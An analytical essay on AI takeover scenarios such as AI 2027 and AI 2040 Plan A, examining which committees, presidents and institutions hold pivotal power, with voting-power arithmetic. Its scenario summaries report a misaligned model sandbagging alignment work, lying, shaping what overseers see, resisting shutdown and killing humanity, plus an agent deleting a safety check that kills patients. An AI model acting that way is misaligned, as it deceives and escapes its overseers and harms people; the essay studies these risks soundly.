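# Whose decisions AI takeover scenarios treat as pivotal, and who is left out

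## What a takeover scenario is and what makes a decision pivotal

A takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could come to control the world against human wishes. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is the best known. In most scenarios, the outcome eventually depends on a choice made by a few people, such as the executives of one company, a committee or a president. Courts, legislatures, employees, the public and other countries tend to have minor roles or none. Readers who take such a story as a guide will rely on the judgment of those few people for safety. The disputes of 2023 to 2026 can help settle whether so few people really hold power over AI.

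A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. It sets out a model's goals, its rules and whose orders it follows in a document called a model specification, or Spec. An early Spec in *AI 2027* combines a few broad aims, such as helping the user and obeying the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. The company trains the model to follow the Spec but has no sure way to check that the training worked. Nobody programmed the model's behaviour line by line, so researchers have to infer from what it does whether it has learned to follow the Spec.

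An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *AI 2027*, this results from fairly ordinary training, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks but rewards honesty only where the graders can tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. The model becomes very good at succeeding at tasks, but it is reliably honest only where somebody can check.

### Why people write them

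Scenario planning is older than AI. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* traces it to war games, which Prussia formalised for officer training in the nineteenth century, and to crisis exercises at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1940s and 1950s. The people who ran those exercises took the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it meant a sketch with just enough detail to convey plot and character. They wanted leaders to think through crises in advance, because a real one would probably move too fast for reflection.

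People who write AI scenarios give much the same reason. The *AI 2027* team compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, and say that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Concrete predictions also let others check later who was right. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that very few people use concrete stories to think about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

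A scenario's purpose affects how to read the decisions in it. A president who decides wisely is a guess about how presidents will act if the scenario is a forecast, but advice to presidents if it is a recommendation. *AI 2027* aims at predictive accuracy and recommends neither of its two endings. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", so the team thought a slower course more likely. *AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five futures against which to test their policies.

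### Branch points

A branch point is a moment in a scenario when a choice sends events towards one ending or another. *AI 2027* has one. Its authors finished the bleak ending first, then went back and wrote a more hopeful continuation from roughly the same premises. Because the two versions share their history up to the choice, the choice has to account for much of the difference between human extinction and human survival. Its importance therefore reflects both a judgment about the world and the way the authors constructed the text.

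Many of the points where scenarios branch involve no choice. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five AI stories with two endings each. In one story from CFG's *The future of AI*, progress is stalling and the leading company gambles on an enormous training run in 2027. In the first ending, the run brings modest gains and investors pull out. In the second, it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers use uncensored copies. The ending depends on whether the run succeeds, which no character in the story chooses.

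Older scenario planning mostly asked how planners should cope with events they didn't control. In one definition that the U.S. Climate Change Science Program collected, what happens in a scenario is "essentially outside our own control". Takeover scenarios with a branch point include the decision-makers in the story, so readers can ask whether the author has picked the right ones.

### Leverage, influence and time

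Suppose a homeowner wants to fell an old oak in his garden. The neighbours tell him they hate the idea. The local council could protect the tree, but an order takes two weeks. The tree surgeon is coming on Saturday and needs about two hours.

The homeowner has decisive leverage, which is the power to change an outcome by one's own choice when nobody else can undo that choice in time. The neighbours have influence, which is the power to make a decision-maker more or less likely to choose something. Influence can be enough to save the tree, but if the homeowner ignores the neighbours, they can do nothing more. The council formally outranks the homeowner and would have decisive leverage with a month's notice, but it has none on Saturday. The tree surgeon can refuse the job, but her refusal saves the tree only if nobody else in town will take it.

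We can see this by asking who could start or stop the action, who could undo it afterwards, and how long each of these took. These questions work equally well on a fictional committee and a real lawsuit. If the quarrel were over a purple fence, the council could take its time, because someone can always repaint a fence. With the oak, the outcome depends on the difference between two hours and two weeks.

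In CFG's story of the downloadable model, a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and copies spread. Protests follow and governments pass laws against publishing such models, but the copies already online stay there. The decision to publish is pivotal because the company could have prevented the spread before release, and nobody could stop it afterward. Whether the company had any right to make that decision for everyone else is a separate question.

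The distinction also helps in judging what a scenario leaves out. If a scenario never mentions courts, the reader learns nothing about what courts would do, and can try adding one to see whether the plot still works. A scenario in which an institution objects and changes nothing does imply something about that institution. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause, but the decision stays with others. This implies that Congress and foreign governments could apply pressure but could not force a change, and one real case in which such a body stopped something in time would be some evidence against that.

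CFG made a choice of this kind explicitly. Its researchers began with 25 conditions that might shape the future of AI and kept nine as the core of their scenarios. The nine include an international safety agreement but not a public backlash, which they defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut AI progress down completely. They classed the backlash as an "upstream" driver, something that makes an agreement or a halt more likely, because they wanted core conditions that do not cause one another. As a result, even a majority that large enters the framework as pressure on whoever signs the treaty.

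### How much one vote counts

Committees are a harder case because ten people can hold decisive leverage together while none of them holds it alone. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is a standard way to quantify one member's share. It is the chance that the member's vote changes the result if all the others vote by coin toss. Lionel Penrose published it in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf independently reinvented it in 1965, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) recount in *A Priori Voting Power*.

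In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten splits six to four. If a motion in a committee of that size needs six votes, a member's vote changes the result only when exactly five of the other nine vote yes. With six or more, the motion passes regardless, and with four or fewer, it fails. If the other nine each vote yes or no independently and with equal probability, exactly five vote yes in 126 of the 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. The member's voting power is therefore 126/512, or about 25%.

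The same counting applies to a large electorate under simple majority, where a voter is pivotal only if the other voters split evenly. Kurth (2008), in *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option*, gives the usual approximation that with n voters, this chance is close to the square root of 2/(πn). For 150 million voters, that is about 0.0065%, or one in 15,000. The committee member's chance is almost 3,800 times as large.

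Felsenthal and Machover defend treating votes as coin tosses, though people don't vote that way, because deliberately ignoring everything known about the voters isolates the power that the voting rule gives by itself. For example, from 1958 to 1972 the six governments in what is now the European Union's Council of Ministers had weighted votes. Germany, France and Italy had four each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed twelve. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others cast exactly eleven votes in favor, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. The rule therefore gave Luxembourg no power. Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side in half of all possible combinations of votes, so a record of successes doesn't show that a voter has power.

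As a description of a real electorate, though, the coin-toss figure is far too high. A coin-tossing country of 150 million would nearly always split within about a hundredth of a percentage point of even, and real countries do not. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, worked from state-by-state forecasts a week before the American presidential election of 2008. They put the average voter's chance of deciding it at one in 60 million, rising to about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. (The Electoral College makes this a different rule from simple majority, so the comparison is rough.)

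The chance of a tie in a large electorate is easy to underestimate. It drops to practically zero if one assumes that every voter is known to lean 51% to one side, but nobody knows the lean exactly. Toby Ord's short proof, which Andrew Gelman discussed in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), allows for this uncertainty. If the election is single-level and the likely vote shares cluster around a single peak, the chance of a tie is at least about twice the underdog's probability of winning, divided by the number of voters. With 150 million voters and an underdog who has a 30% chance of winning, that is at least about one in 250 million. The expected effect of a vote is this tiny chance multiplied by the consequences for a whole country.

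The committee's 25% also depends on assumptions. If each of the other nine members has an 80% chance of voting yes, it falls below 7%. That is still about four million times the average American's chance of casting the deciding vote in 2008, so a committee member is far more likely than a voter to be decisive under any reasonable assumptions.

Another objection is that decisiveness overlooks people who contribute to a result they could not have changed alone. In a vote of six to four, each of the six could have reversed the result alone. In a vote of ten to nothing, nobody could have, but it would be strange to conclude that none of the ten helped to bring it about. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) treats this as a basic flaw and offers a measure that also counts partial contributions. That measure looks better for assigning blame, but the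 older one is more useful for identifying who could have changed the ending of a story.

### What the measure leaves out

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) sets out the two assumptions behind the coin toss, that votes are independent and that each voter is equally likely to go either way. Bargaining violates the assumption of independence. If five of the ten members agree to vote as a bloc, they need only one more vote, and the bloc is decisive in 31 cases out of 32. Each outsider's chance of being decisive drops from one in four to one in 32, though the rules have not changed and everyone still has a vote.

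Agenda-setting also matters, because whoever words the motion decides what happens if the committee ties. A committee of ten whose members vote by coin toss divides five to five about a quarter of the time, and under a six-vote rule a tied motion fails. A tie therefore lets an AI project continue if the motion was to pause it, and pauses the project if the motion was to continue it. In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Under the six-vote rule, by changing their vote, a member of this committee could have blocked about 33% of the motions that pass but rescued only about 20% of those that fail.

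Critics of voting-power theory made a similar point about the European Union, where the Commission drafts the proposals and governments often settle matters before anyone votes. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the theory can combine the rules of several bodies into one composite rule, and that the long haggling before a vote amounts to a series of straw polls shaped by the formal rule. They accept that the measure cannot give the actual power of known voters on a known issue, which also depends on diplomatic skill, political weight and the strength of each member's preferences. They see it mainly as a tool for designing voting rules and a baseline for studying everything else that affects power.

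Treating votes as coin tosses also leaves out the information members receive. Members vote based on what they have heard, so a person who controls the briefing can influence nine votes at once. In a takeover scenario, part of the briefing may come from the AI under discussion.

Finally, the arithmetic holds only if someone carries out the result of the vote. A chief executive can accept a vote to shut a system down and then leave it running, and a misaligned AI that already manages the company's computer security may be able to do the same. In that case the member cannot change what happens, even with a 25% chance of changing the vote.

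## AI 2027: a committee vote of six to four

When the committee in *AI 2027* votes in October 2027, few people outside one company know much about the system it is voting on. That company is OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever American AI company is ahead, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. In January, OpenBrain decides not to release its newest model, Agent-2, partly because tests show that the model might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. Only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials know everything Agent-2 can do. Ten of those staff work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Several people on the project are spying for China.

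In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials from the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the government's AI safety institute. The company wants to stay on good terms with the White House because, according to AI 2027, the executive branch is basically the only body that can still stop it. The President gets a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. His advisers, who come from the tech industry, talk him out of anything drastic, and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's Pentagon contract. Soon afterwards, Chinese agents steal Agent-2. From then on, anyone who wants OpenBrain to slow down has to explain why China wouldn't take the lead.

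### From the memo to the committee

Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times the speed of human thought, so roughly a year passes inside the system every week. An older model, Agent-3, checks its work and finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise ought to make a model worse, so one explanation is that Agent-4 has been doing this work badly on purpose and the noise interferes. Probes, which give a rough reading of what a network is thinking about, also pick up many thoughts about deception and AI takeover while Agent-4 is working on other things. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the probes are prone to false alarms, but the alignment researchers find the pattern worrying enough to circulate an internal memo.

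The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a replacement that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The executives are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. The meetings end without a decision, and then somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*.

Nearly everything that outsiders do in October follows from that leak. The public is furious to learn that Agent-4 exists. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments, which had seen only obsolete models, demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the pace of events, now also worries about a rogue AI, jobs and how much power one private company has. It responds by taking a share of the control, amending OpenBrain's existing Pentagon contract to create an Oversight Committee of company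 leaders and several government employees. AI 2027 mentions no vote in Congress and no review by a court.

The worried researchers want the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because years of progress are happening in weeks and the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government attacked Chinese datacentres or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive, who is pretending to be neutral, suggests a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring.

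### Two votes, or one

In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the successor wins the trust of the government and the military. In mid-2030, an AI that the successor helped design wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. Some humans stay in control.

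If two members of the majority changed sides, the vote in the race ending, which leads to extinction, would become the vote in the slowdown ending, which humanity survives. If only one did, the committee would split five to five. AI 2027 doesn't say what happens in a tie, and it mentions no chair or casting vote. If a tied motion fails, one changed vote would have been enough to stop Agent-4 in the race ending, where the motion is to continue, and to let it carry on in the slowdown ending, where the motion is to slow down.

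AI 2027 doesn't identify the ten committee members or say how many come from the government or how anyone voted, so we can't tell whether the company or the government tipped the balance. Its summary says that the OpenBrain and Defense Department officials who make the decision "stand to lose a lot of power" if they slow down, which gives members from either side a personal reason to continue. A different group might also have needed less convincing. When OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down, AI 2027 says that the evidence was enough for the company's leaders and would have been far more than enough for most people.

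AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. That pressure is the most that anyone outside the committee achieves. But the leak, the backlash and the subpoenas all happen before the story splits, so the committee in the race ending has felt the same pressure, and it votes the other way. Perhaps one or two members care slightly more about the headlines in one ending than in the other. Either way, the pressure at most made a slowdown more likely, so it gave the public influence but not decisive leverage.

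The vote to continue is also less final than it looks, since the committee could reverse itself a week later and humans could probably still shut the AIs down in December. AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future, which leaves about two months to change course. But Agent-4 thinks at 60 times human speed, so it gets around ten years of thinking out of those two months, and its successor is soon managing what the committee sees. Evidence that would make the members halt development never appears, while reassuring evidence arrives quickly and looks excellent.

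In the race ending, the President also gets a chance to pause. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, partly because his own safety experts have frightened him. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he nods. AI 2027 describes no vote this time. The President seems to be an eleventh person who could have changed the outcome, since the scenario puts him on the committee only in the other ending.

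### Congress and the courts

Congress does very little with its powers. After the leak it subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority. AI 2027 does not describe what comes of the subpoenas. In the slowdown ending Congress approves a few payments to workers who have lost their jobs, similar to those made during the COVID pandemic. In the race ending it passes nothing to restrain OpenBrain, and by December its most powerful members are talking to the AI for hours every day.

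AI 2027 explains in a footnote to the events of February that neither Congress nor the courts can stop OpenBrain, because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. Congress is certainly out of the loop until the leak in October, but much less so afterwards. Slowness is also a weak reason, since the payments to workers appear among the events of October 2027, and Congress in this story therefore seems able to legislate within weeks when it agrees on something. Division and deference are stronger reasons. Some legislators want to stop AI because of jobs and others because of misalignment or dangerous capabilities, and they would need two thirds of both houses to override a president who disagreed.

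The courts have one real chance to intervene. In August 2027, the White House draws up a plan to take the datacentres of rival American companies and give them to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. AI 2027 notes that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rivals' chief executives resisted. In the slowdown ending, the President goes ahead in November. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total for AI rises from 20% to 50%.

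The rivals' leaders agree not to sue and to accept token payments for their computers. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new leadership structure.

Judges can rule only on cases that somebody brings, and here the people with the best case accept a share of the power instead of suing. AI 2027 evidently assumes that a lawsuit could have caused serious trouble, which seems to conflict with the claim that courts are too slow to matter. Both could be true, depending on who sues. A company whose computers the government is taking has an obvious claim and every reason to ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids or requires an action. It is much less obvious who could sue to stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4 on its own machines. The deal binds only the people who made it, though. Investors in the five companies see valuable assets go for token payments, and AI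 2027 doesn't say whether any of them objects.

### Staff and the public

OpenBrain's employees have more effect on events than anyone else outside the leadership. Whoever leaks the memo decides whether the public finds out, and nobody can reverse that choice. Without the leak, the executives might settle the matter among themselves, although the White House is getting nervous anyway.

The staff also keep their chief executive in his job. When the White House considers replacing him with someone it trusts, employees protest so intensely that it backs off. The White House could presumably have gone ahead, so the employees influenced the decision but did not have the power to make it. It is less clear that their protest does any good, because the chief executive then proposes carrying on at almost full speed.

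Meanwhile OpenBrain's employees are losing their bargaining power. In May, a new rule requires security clearances for work on the company's models, and some people who sympathise with AI safety lose their access or their jobs because they might leak. Their departure hardly slows the company, since AI already does so much of the work. In June, removing every human researcher would still halve the pace of research, so a strike could have done the same. By September the humans can barely follow what is going on, and a strike that autumn would probably have slowed research much less. After the vote to continue, the alignment team sends more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

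The public dislikes AI throughout the scenario. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. After the leak, 20% name AI as the most important problem facing the country. But people disagree about what to do. In the slowdown ending, some want AI shut down, some want to go faster, some demand that the government step in, and some blame the government. A committee member who wanted to follow public opinion would have had trouble telling what the public wanted, beyond some restraint on AI.

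### Rivals and foreign governments

In July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals push for regulations to slow it down, but they fail because the President is on OpenBrain's side. Four months later, in the slowdown ending, the rivals' leaders are helping to run the merged project. They are the only objectors in the story who get a share of the decision, and they get it because they own computers the government wants.

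Foreign governments mostly have nothing comparable to trade. European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause, but nobody in Washington acts on the demand. Britain thought it would see OpenBrain's models early, because the company had agreed to share them with the British AI safety institute before deployment. But OpenBrain defines deployment as release outside the company, so the agreement doesn't cover models it uses only internally. Taiwan does have something to trade, since its chipmaker TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, but it appears in the story only as a place that China might blockade or invade.

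China matters more, though mainly through its actions rather than its requests. It steals Agent-2 and stays about two months behind, which supplies the main argument for continuing. Its arms control overtures in August lead nowhere. In the slowdown ending, it wants a mutual slowdown badly enough to consider war, but the two sides still fail to agree on one in December.

Congress, most of the staff, the public and foreign leaders therefore appear in the story as pressure on the people who decide. Other groups play no part. No judge rules on anything, and no governor or state attorney general (a state's chief legal officer) tries to stop OpenBrain or even find out what it is doing. State governments are mentioned once, in the February footnote, which lists preemption (federal law displacing state law) among the favours the White House could do the company.

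### A larger committee

The merger in the slowdown ending makes the committee bigger. It now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The members know that they are about to control something enormously powerful, and a few of them are fantasising about taking over the world. The existing Spec is vague about whose orders the AI should follow, but the chain of command seems to end with the company's leaders. So the committee writes some rules:

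- Any change to the Spec needs sign-off from the full committee.
- The AI ranks formal orders from the committee above orders from individual project leaders, and theirs above everyone else's on the project.
- The AI should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, apart from those of ordinary consumers, so that nobody can get superintelligent help in plotting against the others.

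These are sensible rules for people who don't trust one another. They do much less for everyone else. The members do wonder whether they need safeguards against the committee itself becoming too hungry for power, and whether the Spec should balance everyone's interests or only those of Americans. Mostly they avoid answering. (The authors take up the danger of a power grab in their appendices.)

The first rule is also ambiguous. If sign-off from the full committee means every member must agree, any member can block a change. This would prevent one faction from rewriting the Spec in its own favour. But it would also protect a Spec that already puts the committee in charge, because a single member could stop the others from giving the power back.

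The committee has to decide who can use its AI in the 2028 presidential election. By March, its newest model, Safer-3, could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Some members argue that the sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want, since this helps the public too. Others reply that the same argument applies to rival candidates. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might blow the whistle if it didn't. Its members also expect that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if the committee controlled who won.

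The committee members worry about how Congress and the courts would react, which they would have no reason to do if they thought those institutions were powerless. Prompting this worry may be the most useful thing Congress and the courts do in the scenario, and they do it without acting.

Voters have less to choose from than the equal access suggests. Most of them want AI to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. In September, the Vice President is running for president, and people at town halls ask him who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats, without mentioning the company executives who may make up half of it. His opponent argues that Congress should control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow. This mostly satisfies the public,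 and he wins easily in November.

The Vice President is right that the situation is changing from month to month, and a small group may have to make the daily decisions. But he gives no reason why the committee should also write its own rules. Eleven months have passed since the first vote, and in that time Congress could have passed a law on who sits on the committee, what it may do and who can remove its members. The committee could then have acted quickly under that law.

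It is also unclear how much weight the public's acceptance deserves. In May, OpenBrain had released a smaller version of its superhuman AI with instructions to improve public sentiment about AI, which nobody disclosed to the public. By September, voters had been using it for about four months. The AI may not have decided the election, since voters had other reasons to feel better, including a peace treaty with China. But the committee was answering to voters whose opinion of AI its own product was instructed to improve.

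### The President races China

The slowdown does not last long. In February 2028 Safer-3 sets out three strategies for dealing with China. The United States could hold back and let China overtake it, make a deal that gave each side most of what it wanted, or race ahead until it could crush China militarily or destroy it from the inside, at the risk of nuclear war. The President consults his advisers and the Oversight Committee and chooses the race. AI 2027 again describes no vote. Both countries start rapidly building robot factories and weapons, and the tension eases only in July, when the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty.

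In April, OpenBrain faces a decision much like the one in October. It has built Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than any human. Tests suggest that Safer-4 is aligned, but AIs wrote most of them, and some researchers beg for more time. OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. Carrying on for the same reason led to extinction in the race ending, but here the alignment methods turn out to have worked, and the result is cures for many diseases and settlements across the solar system.

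In AI 2027, changing two votes in October was necessary for survival, but it wasn't enough. The slowdown gave a larger team of researchers a few months to find methods that worked, and the people in charge then gambled on those methods with China close behind. If the methods had failed, the vote to slow down could have ended in extinction too.

### What the authors endorse

*AI 2027* recommends neither ending, but its authors think slowing down in October is the better choice. They reject many of the other decisions in both endings, and they regard the slowdown ending as optimistic about how hard alignment is. They describe it as their best guess at how people might muddle through with hard work, some luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They wouldn't aim for it, although they suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for something like it. In November 2025 they added a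 note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

AI 2027 treats the small committee's power as a risk. Its summary labels the last stage of the slowdown ending "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and warns that a few company leaders and officials will make pivotal decisions with little oversight. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the two endings more bluntly as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040*, published that month by the group behind AI 2027, recommends spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

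## Who decides in other scenarios, from rival AI companies to a US-China deal

In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project gives the pivotal choice to an American president instead of a committee of ten. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues wrote the scenario, which begins in a world much like the one in *AI 2027*. The president strikes a deal with China, both countries slow down, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

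The scenario's 2028 presidential election is mostly about AI, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and in 2029 the winner puts one of the competing agendas into effect. The team sketches five options:

- Plan A is a deal with China to slow down.
- Plan B is to sabotage other countries' AI projects and so gain time.
- Plan C is to spend America's lead on safety, roughly as in AI 2027.
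- Plan D is to race to superintelligence.
- Plan S is to shut the whole race down.

Voters therefore matter more here than in *AI 2027*, where the election comes a year after the decisive vote and every candidate promises much the same thing. If one candidate offers a deal and another a race, voters can choose the ending, provided the winner keeps the promise.

The president chooses well because the writers decided that he would. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while every other country pursues its own interests. So the scenario is no evidence that a real president would make this choice, but it can test whether China would accept such an offer and whether the deal would last. The team puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%, according to the summary Rodriguez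 and Cox (2026) published with their interview of Daniel Kokotajlo.

### Why China says yes

The writers think China would accept the deal mainly because it is losing. In the scenario's 2029, America has better AI and many more chips, and its lead is growing, so an enforced tie would suit China better than continuing the race. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the team's more general claim that the deal appeals to anyone worried about concentrated power, except those who would otherwise hold it.

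A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China would see itself as losing. It says America leads in AI by perhaps eight months, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal but America would have more. That is fair, but a deal would still require the leading side to be frightened enough to give up its lead and the other side to admit that it is behind.

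### What holds the deal together

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both want to cheat. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They trace the existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed datacentres that the other side can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that this would account for about 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

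Training of new models stops everywhere at first. When it resumes, companies have to publish their research methods, though not the finished models. There is no global regulator. Each country regulates its own companies and watches what the others are doing.

The penalty for breaking the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence. In a passage that *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes, China builds its new datacentres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, China will destroy its machines in Canada before American and Canadian forces can seize them, and America will do the same in Mongolia. The two hosts get money, jobs and a share in the AI economy because they would be hard to defend against the rival power. Mowshowitz quotes one reader, Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters agreeing to this, however good the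 terms.

Under this arrangement, one wise US president is enough to start Plan A, but a reckless successor or Chinese leader could end it alone. The deal has to last from about 2029 to 2040, and a president who takes office in January 2029 has to leave by January 2037, so at least one successor must keep a deal that someone else made.

The critical essay also questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but no similar signal exists for dangerous AI research, so the two governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A government that saw the other preparing to use the switch couldn't be sure that AI was the reason.

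### A phone call in 2031

In one example of how the two countries would settle a dispute, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI models learn on the job in 2031. The method could be very valuable, but safety checks at the time depend on testing models before use, and a model that keeps learning might change after passing the test. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits everywhere notice. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. Eventually the US President calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too.

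*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the general rule that a practice gets banned everywhere if most nations consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". Other countries' influence under this rule depends on what happens when America and China disagree. Suppose that America and China have 40% of the clout each, and the rest of the world votes as a bloc with 20%. If a simple majority decides, any two of the three can outvote the third, so the rest of the world has as much voting power as America. But if either America or China can walk away, nothing happens unless both agree. Together they already have 80%, so the rest of the world's votes never change a result, as was true of Luxembourg's votes under the European Economic Community's qualified majority rule before 1973.

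The phone call looks much more like the second case. Astral Codex Ten also describes the other countries as observers who don't really vote and follow the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Letting them break ties would give them real power, but the critical essay asks why either America or China would accept that.

The essay's main objection is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes short of mutual destruction. International agreements normally narrow what the parties can bargain over, as the essay illustrates with the World Trade Organization's dispute system. Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to add, and that even improvising case by case would be better than the present situation. He invited critics to suggest something better. He may be right that it would be an improvement, but case-by-case bargaining makes the most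 important decisions of the 2030s depend on how two leaders get along on the phone.

The two leaders would also have many decisions to make. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an American regulator with 200 staff handling complaints about Indian, European and Brazilian models at once. An Indian company finds a technique that makes its model subtly smarter, and other companies copy it before the regulator has raised it with India. When the President hears about it, he is busy with a war and a conference about fish. The two leaders could ban the technique if they acted early, but nobody tells them in time.

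### Congress, the companies and the voters

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario treats the United States as if the President could simply give orders. Private companies own the laboratories and datacentres. Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, states influence construction and energy, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Any of these could delay Plan A, and the Senate could refuse a treaty.

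The team accepts part of this. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it says that it discussed American domestic governance only briefly, feels especially uncertain about it and knows less about it than about other parts of the plan. It also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose a great deal of power. A lawsuit seems almost certain, because these companies are rich and have good lawyers, and the President would be telling them where to put their computers and ordering them to publish their secrets. They would also get a worse bargain than the companies in *AI 2027*, where those that lose their computers get a share of control in return for not suing.

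By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, so few could put pressure on anyone by going on strike. Astral Codex Ten reports that people live on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 because AI makes the economy grow so fast. But the government pays the dividend, so people depend on their votes to protect it.

Voters in Plan A do get better advice on how to vote. Plan A hopes that AI forecasters will show voters, politicians and journalists where each policy would probably lead, making good policies easier to pass. Voters in AI 2027 also talk to a very capable AI, but OpenBrain has secretly told it to improve their opinion of AI. Plan A tries to prevent such secret manipulation by letting outsiders see how companies train their models and by having many companies compete. These measures would make it harder, but voters would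 still have to trust someone to read and explain the published research.

Around 2040, once people are very confident that AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but if one of them attempts a coup or tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. This gives the AI decisive leverage over a state's gravest decisions. A veto that leaders could cancel at will wouldn't stop a coup, so the handover probably has to be close to permanent.

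### Three companies a month apart

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), developed with help from the AI Futures Project, changes two things about *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4, the misaligned model, fights back when people try to shut it down.

Competition makes the companies release their models sooner. In early summer 2027, a NeuroMorph model updating a hospital network's software removes a safety check to make the software run faster, and four patients die. Protests break out in several states. Congress then passes a long-debated bill that requires the companies to give their most capable models to the Department of Energy for national security tests. In AI 2027, Congress never passes a comparable law.

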